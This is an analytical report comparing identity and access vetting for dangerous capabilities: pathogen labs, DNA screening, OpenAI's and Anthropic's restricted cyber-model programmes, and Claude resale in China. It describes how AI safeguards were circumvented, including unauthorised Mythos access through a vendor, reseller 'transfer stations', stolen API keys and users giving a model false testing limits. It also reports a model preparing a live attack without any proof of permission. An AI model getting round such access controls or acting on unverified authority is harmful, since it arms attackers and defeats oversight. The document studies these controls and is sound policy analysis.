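The nationality rule is much narrower than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lists Iran, Cuba and North Korea among the designated countries, but not China or Russia. A Chinese virologist with a valid visa can therefore pass the check, as can an Iranian with a green card. Officials may still refuse either of them if a federal agency reasonably suspects them of being a foreign agent, according to eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*.

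Other categories exclude people who have shown no sign of intending harm. Someone who used marijuana within the past year is ineligible, even in a state that allows it. A foreign national with only a work permit is also ineligible, because the FBI requires a valid visa or permanent residence.

### Who the check turns away

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals that year and denied access to 18 people:

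| Reason for denial in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Unlawfully in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a serious crime | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Formal finding about mental health | 1 |
| Under indictment for a serious crime | 1 |

The rule on nationals of terrorism-sponsoring countries led to no denials. Laboratories may avoid nominating people they know it excludes, so the lack of denials can't show whether the rule keeps anyone out.

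By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 restricted persons, or about one in 177. That rate doesn't show how many dangerous people the check stopped. Most of the reasons people were restricted in 2024 were ones that any background check would find, and an applicant with a clean record and bad intentions would pass.

The evidence about wrongful denials is better. *NSABB Briefing*, a 2009 presentation by Weyant and Snyder, CDC and FBI officials, reports 51 appeals since the programme began, of which 21 succeeded. In 2024 all four appeals failed. The early check evidently produced a good number of wrongful denials, and people got access back because they had a right to appeal.

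Even this small programme took far longer to set up than the 90 minutes Anthropic had. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 applications pending, 628 of them for more than 45 days, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The FBI took until June 2004 to reduce the total to 401.

The check also continues after approval. The FBI's fingerprint system automatically reports any arrest of an approved person, and Homeland Security's database sends similar alerts about foreign-born applicants. An approval now lasts at most three years, down from five in 2009.

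In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. A release can be as minor as a needle stick or a spill that exposes a worker, and none of the 273 caused illness. Organisations outside the programme, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the releases. Eight of the losses were due to poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. These numbers are reassuring, but they depend on laboratories noticing and reporting incidents. An inventory is also a less reliable safeguard for bacteria than for chemicals, because bacteria multiply.

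### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went to two US senators and several media organisations. The spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had mailed the letters alone.

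Investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case. They concluded that the spores descended from a flask known as RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. They then used interviews, laboratory notebooks, emails and alibis to rule out everyone else who could have reached the flask in the days before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

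The scientific part of that case is weaker than the department made it sound. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports a National Academies committee's review of it, which the FBI requested. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories use for research. It found genetic similarities with the flask that were consistent with the FBI's conclusion, but said that the data did not rule out other sources. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The spores very likely came from a laboratory stock, but the case against Ivins in particular depends much more on his access, his hours in the laboratory and his behaviour.

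Another scientist, Steven Hatfill, came under public suspicion in 2002, partly because he had once had access to the Ames strain at the same institute. The FBI later cleared him because room-access records showed that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

The anthrax letters came before the current checks. Congress passed the law on restricted persons in October 2001, while people were still dying, and the law behind the laboratory programme the following year. But a records search probably would not have stopped an attacker like the one the Justice Department describes. The department cites emails Ivins wrote about his worsening mental health before the attacks. A criminal records search would not find private emails, and mental illness alone does not make someone a restricted person. Nor should it, since very few people with a mental illness are dangerous.

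In 2012 the government also began requiring employers to carry out checks. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a "Tier 1" category for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. Laboratories must assess people before giving them access to these agents and monitor them afterwards. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations held Tier 1 agents.

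The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests that the employer look at an applicant's past jobs, degrees and minor offences, and ask referees about the applicant's honesty, emotional stability and conflicting loyalties. After approval, staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour by themselves or their colleagues. The program gives two examples of employees it hopes to catch: one whom outsiders coerce into helping them, and one who starts to misuse pathogens after a significant life event.

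These checks address the insider problem more directly than the FBI's search does, because a colleague may notice a change that no database records. But they depend on people being willing to report a friend, and an employee who fears losing access may hide a problem instead of asking for help. Nobody can measure the benefit from outcomes alone. The programme says that work in its laboratories has caused no illness or death among the general public since 2003, but deliberate attacks are so rare that this might have been true without the 2012 rules.

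### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratory checks protect existing stocks of a pathogen, but someone could order part of a pathogen from a company that makes DNA without ever entering a registered laboratory. U.S. law bars everyone from making the smallpox virus without the government's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. For most other DNA sequences, the main safeguard is the company that receives the order.

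Many of these companies screen both the customer and the sequence. They check that the customer exists, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the material, and they compare the order with known dangerous sequences. If the order matches one, the company asks harder questions about the customer. A harmless order from the same customer can go through quickly, so companies do the expensive part of the check only for the few orders that need it.

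Published tests suggest that the screening has worked unevenly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers filled test orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested only the screening software, using AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. After the makers updated the software, it caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The first test is the better guide to what a determined customer could have obtained, because it covered the companies' decisions as well as their software.

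In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every provider to screen. A customer refused by one company could therefore buy from another with weaker checks, much as TD Bank attracted money launderers whom other banks might have turned away.

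### What a hosted model could copy

An AI developer can most easily copy the two-part check on DNA orders, because the developer sees both the account and the request. It can use a biology classifier to pick out the few requests that require a vetted user.

A developer can also keep the number of users small, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, if it separates the dangerous capability from the rest of the model. It could require each organisation to name its users, justify their access and report when they leave, as laboratories do. Developers' programmes for giving vetted users access to cyber capabilities already rely partly on employers. But a laboratory that neglects these duties can lose its registration and have to stop its work, while a company that loses access to one model may be able to switch to another.

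Physical custody is much harder to reproduce for an AI model. An approved scientist who wants to misuse a pathogen has to get it out of a controlled room and still needs the skill to use it, whereas an approved user of a model can copy an answer in seconds and send it to anyone. A developer does have an advantage over a laboratory in investigating misuse, because it can keep the full text of every exchange. After the anthrax letters, investigators had to reconstruct who had done what from notebooks and entry records. A developer could search its logs the same day, although by then the user might already have shared the answer.

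Access to government records is the condition that an AI developer can't create for itself. No private company can search classified FBI files or get an alert when a user is arrested. But the government could tell the developer the result of a check it has already done. A scientist from one registered laboratory who visits another can already ask the government to confirm their approval to the host. The eCFR provides for this only between registered organisations, so extending it to an AI developer would probably require a rule change.

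Even then, the list of approved people would be a poor guide to who should get answers about biology. It contains 8,902 people who need to handle particular organisms. A doctor treating an unusual infection or a vaccine designer who works only on a computer may have an equally good reason to ask without needing approval to handle those organisms.

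## Vetted access to cyber models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a vetting scheme for one dangerous capability, finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI takes applications from individuals and organisations, while Anthropic chooses which organisations to invite. Neither company can search the criminal and intelligence records that the FBI uses to vet people who handle pathogens, so they depend on identity checks, employers and monitoring.

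The companies vet users because defenders and attackers need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who plans to attack a system that runs it. More advanced requests are no easier to tell apart, because defenders also write working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a repair.

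As a result, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also expected other developers to offer similar abilities soon, including in open-weight models, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. If OpenAI's expectation is right, vetting could be worthwhile even if it delays attackers by only a few months.

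### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check were blocked less often on security work, and a small number of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

On April 14, OpenAI widened the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do toward verifying who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective tests, such as identity verification, to manual decisions.

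OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how the access levels differed in May. A user first asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary model refused an unapproved user and suggested joining the programme, but it wrote the demonstration for an approved user. The user then asked to try the demonstration on a live system. The ordinary model refused even an approved user, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, available only to a smaller group, prepared the attack. The request, as printed, contained no evidence that the user had permission to test that system, so the safety of the answer depended on how well OpenAI had vetted the user beforehand.

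In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red. It has since released stronger models and changed what each tier unlocks. OpenAI had these rules at the end of November 2026:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, organisations, governments | Organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
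| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Users with Red access can get far more help with advanced cyber work than users with Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for such work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

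Blue made so little difference on this test because it removes only one of two causes of refusals. OpenAI screens requests with systems outside the model and also trains the model to refuse. Blue removes the outside screening, which helps with work such as analysing malicious software or checking a fix. The model still refuses the advanced requests, so a user who wants to make them needs a model with different training. OpenAI designed the test, which measures whether a model attempts the work and not how well it does it, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in access.

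Blue approval also no longer covers OpenAI's stronger general models. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI sells Astra to ordinary subscribers with its safeguards on, but users with only Blue approval get no extra help from it on security work. The company says it is working to change this.

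### How OpenAI checks applicants

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to meet the key requirement. The key holds a login secret that the user can't copy to another device, and OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it. A thief with only a stolen password can't get in, but an approved user can still lend the key to somebody else.

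Organisations go through a different review, in which they may have to describe their security team, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. An administrator has to submit the application and, after approval, turn on the reduced refusals for particular employees or software projects. In May, OpenAI let organisations vouch for the security of their own login systems instead of following the account rules for individuals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of the same name on November 5. Requests to that model must also come from network addresses that the organisation has registered.

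An approved organisation may use Daybreak only for its own internal work. It can't resell access, build the model into a product for customers or let outsiders use it. In June, OpenAI told organisations to reserve a whole account or workspace for this work. Now a company that also serves customers from its account can turn Daybreak on for internal projects alone. Without the internal-use rule, OpenAI often wouldn't know whose questions it was answering. It warned in April that it knew less about who was using its models when customers reached them through other companies' platforms.

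Security firms can get an exception. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models on behalf of their clients. The partner keeps control of the model, agrees with the client on what to test, and reviews the findings. This arrangement works best when the partner's own experts enter the requests. OpenAI also lets partners include the models in security products. If a client's staff can direct such a product, OpenAI relies on the partner to decide what the staff may ask.

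There is no known public count of the people and organisations OpenAI has admitted, turned down or removed for misuse. In April it said it was expanding the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but these were goals. Without the real numbers, outsiders can't calculate a false acceptance rate, and the lack of known misuse by approved users is weak evidence that the vetting works.

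### Approved users who lost access

More is known about users OpenAI locked out. Around August 19, 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum reported that their Blue access had vanished without warning. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they had passed verification eight days earlier, and another said they had used the programme for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and told them to verify again.

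Several users then failed the new check or could not start it. One wrote that the page blocked further attempts after three failures. Another said that support staff had confirmed the technical issue but could not restore the earlier approval. These complaints are unverified, but OpenAI later apologised for what it called "our error".

That apology does not specify the error. OpenAI wrote that it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The faulty process may have approved some people without a proper check, in which case removing their access corrected the mistake. If so, the same flaw may have caused both false acceptances and false rejections, because OpenAI could not tell which accounts deserved approval without rechecking everyone affected.

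The tighter account rules also caused problems for at least one existing user. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the programme since April reported that their work email address did not qualify for the newly required security settings. The user opened a personal account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff and passed the identity check, but OpenAI still refused access.

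OpenAI says that its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This protects the process from applicants who are good at persuading them, but it leaves honest applicants with no real appeal. Many early appeals in the US pathogen programme succeeded, and an AI developer with a newer and more automated check has little reason to expect fewer mistakes.

### Project Glasswing

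Anthropic began by admitting far fewer users. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and said the model was too good at finding software flaws for a wider release. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing by early June. Those firms were due to receive Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5.

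Early results suggest that access helped defenders. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best argument for starting with large software makers is that approving one company can protect a huge number of people who never use the model themselves.

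Glasswing was by invitation only, so a security team could not get access by applying and passing a test. The US government's June list of approved institutions no longer binds Anthropic, and the company's criteria for access to the current model, Mythos 5.2, are unclear.

### The April 2026 breach

Even this small programme failed to keep unauthorized users out. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, about two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents its reporters had seen.

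*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group got in partly through the access of one member, who worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic had chosen its partner companies carefully, but people it had never vetted reached the model through access it had given to a supplier.

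David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, called the leak almost inevitable, arguing that 40 companies probably meant thousands of people with access. His point about numbers is sound, but it doesn't explain this breach very well. The reported route ran through a supplier to Anthropic, not a Glasswing company, so better vetting of the 40 companies would not have closed it.

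Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get the model, China must already have had it. The breach makes that more plausible, because a foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a few enthusiasts, but it isn't evidence that such a service got in.

The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published its article, so any monitoring by Anthropic had failed to end that access for about two weeks. Anthropic is not known to have published its findings, so it is unclear how many people used the model, what they asked it, when Anthropic shut them out, and whether anyone else had used the same route.

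### Vetting a person and vetting an organisation

OpenAI can use an identity check to confirm who someone is, but not whether they work in security. Anyone can claim to be an independent researcher, and many good ones have no employer or degree to prove it.

An organisation is much easier to investigate than an individual. It has a public record, other clients and a contract that it doesn't want to lose. It can also discipline staff who break the rules and confirm that an employee has a reason to use the model. But the developer then leaves part of the vetting to an administrator whom it has probably never met, and one approval may cover hundreds of people.

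A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that 50 people at each approved firm can use a model, and that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 firms there are 2,000 users, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.18.

With 200 firms there are 10,000 users, and the chance rises to about 63%. If each firm let only five people use the model, the chance would fall to about 10%. It therefore depends as much on how many people each approval covers as on how many firms are approved. The calculation leaves out suppliers, which were the problem in April, and hackers who break into an approved firm.

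OpenAI's current rules for organisations deal with part of this. Administrators can limit Daybreak to named employees, and the registered network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber should make a stolen key much less useful outside the company. But OpenAI still has to trust the administrator's list. It could ask a sample of approved organisations to show who has access and why, as inspectors do at registered pathogen laboratories. The developers would also have to apply the same checks to their own contractors.

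### Linking the checks to the subject

An AI developer can combine vetting with a filter on the subject of each request, as DNA companies do with orders. In Wybitul's proposal, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and decides what proof a user needs for each. When the model produces an answer in a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user has supplied that proof. If not, it refuses and names the check the user would have to pass. When the filter is unsure, the system might answer anyway but keep fuller records.

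For moderate risks, Wybitul would rely on the commercial identity check that costs under $2. For high risks, he would require a professional certificate, such as approval to work with dangerous pathogens. He argues that a developer can start with requests it already refuses. Honest users then lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal as before or get verified and receive an answer.

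Daybreak follows this plan quite closely. The ordinary model's refusal in May directed the user to the vetting programme, and users who pass a stronger check get more help. Experience so far supports Wybitul's claim that honest users can benefit, at least when verification works.

His argument about safety holds only if the check keeps out most adversaries, because anyone who passes gets help that the developer used to refuse to everyone. A $2 check is not strong enough for the most dangerous help. The American who ran a laptop farm for North Korean workers charged about $570 for each company they deceived, and a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars from one break-in could easily pay that much to borrow an identity. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it reserves Red for organisations. Somebody has to review each applicant, which costs far more than $2.

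Access is also harder to restrict in cybersecurity than in biology. Questions about pathogens are rare, but looking for mistakes in code is an ordinary part of programming. This is one reason OpenAI leaves routine code review open to everyone. And security work has no equivalent of a laboratory approval that every serious practitioner needs.

The most important fact about a security request is often whether the user has permission to test the system. Neither an identity check nor a category such as "advanced attacks" can establish this. OpenAI asks users to promise that they will test only systems they own or have authority to test, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets. A dishonest user can break the promise and give the model false limits. A developer could require proof that the user controls the target, as website owners provide when they obtain a security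 certificate. That would help with live systems, but not with someone studying a copy of widely used software, who needs no permission to look for flaws and could misuse any they find.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would restrict entire AI systems instead of particular subjects. Its authors, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, rate a system from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

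T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety).

A coding agent with ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 2 would therefore be in tier 3, which only vetted organisations could use. The rule is deliberately cautious, since one severe risk is enough to restrict a system, but it suits general models poorly. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly be in tier 3, so OpenAI would have to withdraw it from every ordinary subscriber, including those who use it to edit letters. Daybreak restricts only the security help and leaves the rest of the model available. This serves the same purpose with much less loss to users, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold.

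Toh and Jain have a better answer to who should decide. They want regulators or independent institutes to run the tiers, so that companies don't judge their own customers. An outside body could publish one set of criteria for all developers and, if its rules allowed, hear appeals. They acknowledge that their plan needs capable institutions and coordination between countries, and that restricting the best systems concentrates power.

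### Independent and foreign researchers

Independent researchers fare worst under the current arrangement. They can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions for a few individuals. In OpenAI's own test, the model available to the rest completed 2.0% of advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for a model that researchers at approved firms can use. Glasswing was for organisations and took no applications. These restrictions exclude some of the people best placed to find flaws that large companies have missed.

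In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money should help a hospital or water company that can't afford the tools. It does little for a researcher who could pay but doesn't belong to an organisation that OpenAI would approve.

Access also depends on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and says it can't approve accounts where the programme is unavailable. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers whose countries lack the usual certificates, but OpenAI describes no such route for people in excluded regions. The US government's June exemption for Mythos 5 helped foreign researchers only if they worked for a listed institution.

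Approved organisations could sponsor outside researchers. A university or a company with a bug bounty programme could vouch for people it has worked with for years, whose past reports would be better evidence of skill and good faith than a passport. But sponsorship is delegated access, which was the weak point in April. The developer would need to know each sponsored researcher's name and issue separate logins, so that it could close one account without cutting off the sponsor.

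## Anthropic's regional ban and the resale of Claude in China

Anthropic bars people in China, Russia and some other countries from using Claude, and it has tightened the ban several times since 2025. Customers in China can still buy access from resellers, often for much less than Anthropic charges. To enforce the ban, Anthropic has to find the excluded people among everyone who uses an ordinary commercial product, whereas the cyber programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic admit only a limited number of approved users.

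### How the restrictions grew

Anthropic publishes a list of countries where people may use Claude, and its terms prohibit use anywhere else. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that new users have to supply a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. These checks show where the phone number and card come from, which is only a rough guide to where the user is.

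Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries registered in other countries. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic also worried that these companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

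The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among other firms, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that this was the first time a US AI company had limited sales in this way. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions.

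In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. An Anthropic spokesperson said the check affected only a "small group of users", according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Qian was still using Claude from mainland China through a VPN without having to verify her identity.

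Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12, led to reports in Russia of a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the list of supported countries had not changed since May and that the rule on employees was already in force. The rules exclude:

- anyone who is physically in an unsupported region
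- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees in any country
- companies in which people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake

None of these depends on citizenship, and each requires information that Anthropic mostly can't see:

| Anthropic's check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to start | Where the user is, if a VPN or reseller is in between |
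| Phone number and card | The country that issued them | Who uses the account |
| Company registration details | Where the company is registered | Owners the company doesn't mention |
| Identity document and selfie | Whether a face matches a document | Where the person lives and works |

### Russian passport holders living abroad

From October 1, 2026, users in Russia reported that Anthropic was closing their accounts. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) names one of them as Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the technology company Yandex. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have restricted about 90% of its active users in Russia by the end of November. Only Anthropic knows the true number,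 but if the estimate is roughly right, the company can remove most users in a country when it tries. The rules clearly covered these people, but many of them had paid for months before Anthropic acted.

Reports from Russians living abroad are more troubling. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a paid subscription who was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic asked for identification and suspended the account immediately after the user uploaded a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems, and another user appealed but did not get the account back.

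Anthropic has confirmed that it bars people by location and company ownership, checks some users' identity, and sometimes bans accounts after a check. It has not confirmed that a Russian passport leads to a ban, and had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on October 29. One user published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified that the letter is genuine or that nationality alone caused the suspensions.

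There are other possible explanations. Access from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), so a Russian in Georgia who opened Claude during a visit home might have triggered one. Some of the suspended users may also work remotely for Russian companies, which the rules prohibit. People whose Russian passports were accepted had little reason to post about it. Some users with Chinese passports reported losing their accounts and others reported keeping them, which counts against a ban on every passport from an unsupported country.

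Still, the timing of the suspensions suggests that the passport played a part. If Anthropic treats a Russian passport as evidence of living in Russia, it is wrongly barring people whom its own rules allow. The result may depend on which document a user picks. Anthropic also accepts driver's licences, and a New Zealand licence would have shown a New Zealand address or issuer but not Russian citizenship. When Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* described the new check, the reasons for a ban included creating an account from an unsupported region. Anthropic's help page now mentions "a variety of reasons" and gives repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as the only example, so a suspended user can't tell which fact to dispute.

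### How resellers supply Claude

People in China call a reseller's service a "transfer station". It is a server outside China that passes a customer's requests to Anthropic as if they were its own and sends back the answers. The customer pays the reseller in yuan and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign credit card. Anthropic sees only the reseller's account and network address.

Qian divides the market into three parts. Suppliers provide accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. Resellers run the servers, collect the money and replace accounts that Anthropic closes. Customers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies, and some of them resell access in smaller amounts. Few businesses handle the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly.

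This is why banning accounts does little damage to the market. When Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, suppliers still have other accounts to sell and customers still want Claude. Qian writes that a replacement service can start within hours. Resellers also face little legal pressure in China. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, which most resellers haven't done, but the authorities rarely punish small resellers and are not especially keen to stop developers from using American models.

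Resellers usually charge 1 yuan, roughly 15 US cents, for usage that costs $1 at the official price. Discounts range from 70% to 90% and sometimes reach 95%. A reseller that bought access at full price would lose money on every sale, so resellers must be paying less for access or earning money in some other way. Qian describes both. Some exploit free trial credit, educational discounts and subscriptions that several customers share. Some inflate the usage they bill for, or deliver a cheaper model than the customer chose. A reseller can also keep every question and answer and could sell them as training data.

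The evidence for these practices varies a good deal:

| Claim about the market | Qian's basis for it |
|---|---|
| Resellers operate openly at a fraction of official prices | Public listings that rank services by price and reliability |
| Some deliver cheaper models than they advertise | Customers' complaints and an outside audit |
| Recruiters pay people in poorer countries to pass identity checks | Informal conversations, desk research and a precedent at another company |
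| Stolen payment cards fund a large share of the accounts | Difficult to verify |
| Resellers systematically collect and sell customers' conversations | Unverified |

On the last claim, several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that resellers make their real profit by selling the records. Collections of Claude's reasoning also circulate online with no clear source, but nobody has traced one to a particular reseller. Qian writes that customers' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which goes further than her evidence.

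Paid identity checks have a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human. Traders charged under $30 for access based on scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya. Even if Anthropic correctly matches a face to an identity document, it may still not know who will use the account. Employers had the same problem with North Korean workers, whose American helpers sometimes passed every check in person.

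### Stolen keys

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that many resellers rely on secret keys stolen from companies with legitimate accounts. In some cases it investigated, thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the owner noticed. The AI developer normally bills the owner of the key, who has little chance of getting the money back.

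Unit 42 investigates break-ins and sells protection against them, so it sees more of the criminal part of the market than of students sharing subscriptions. It doesn't say what share of resold access comes from theft. Stolen keys are a serious problem for any rule based on identity, because the company behind the account is an approved customer. Stricter checks on new accounts would not stop someone from using a key stolen from an existing one.

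Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The customer's spending could have revealed the theft sooner, since a sudden jump in usage is one of the few signs that both the developer and the customer can see. Unit 42 therefore recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual usage, and keys that expire quickly.

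### Buyers who got a different model

Nobody knows how much of what resellers sell as a leading model actually comes from that model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested this for a few "shadow APIs", its term for services that sell indirect access to a model, get around regional limits and don't disclose where they get that access.

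The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched other published code for the same services and traced 17 services in 187 papers. Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where they couldn't easily buy direct access.

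Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Customers who had paid those four in advance, or built products on them, would have had to find another service.

The researchers then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and compared the answers from these 24 combinations with those from the official versions. One test used fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and compares the pattern of its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official model without failing outright.

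Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical exam correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. On tests of whether a model would produce harmful text, some resold versions scored lower than the official one and others scored nearly twice as high.

A failed fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, that the reseller used another model, because the test relies on probabilities. The audit tested models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, but not Claude, and Zhang and colleagues warn against applying the results to the other 14 services. The 46% figure therefore doesn't show what share of Claude customers in China are using another model.

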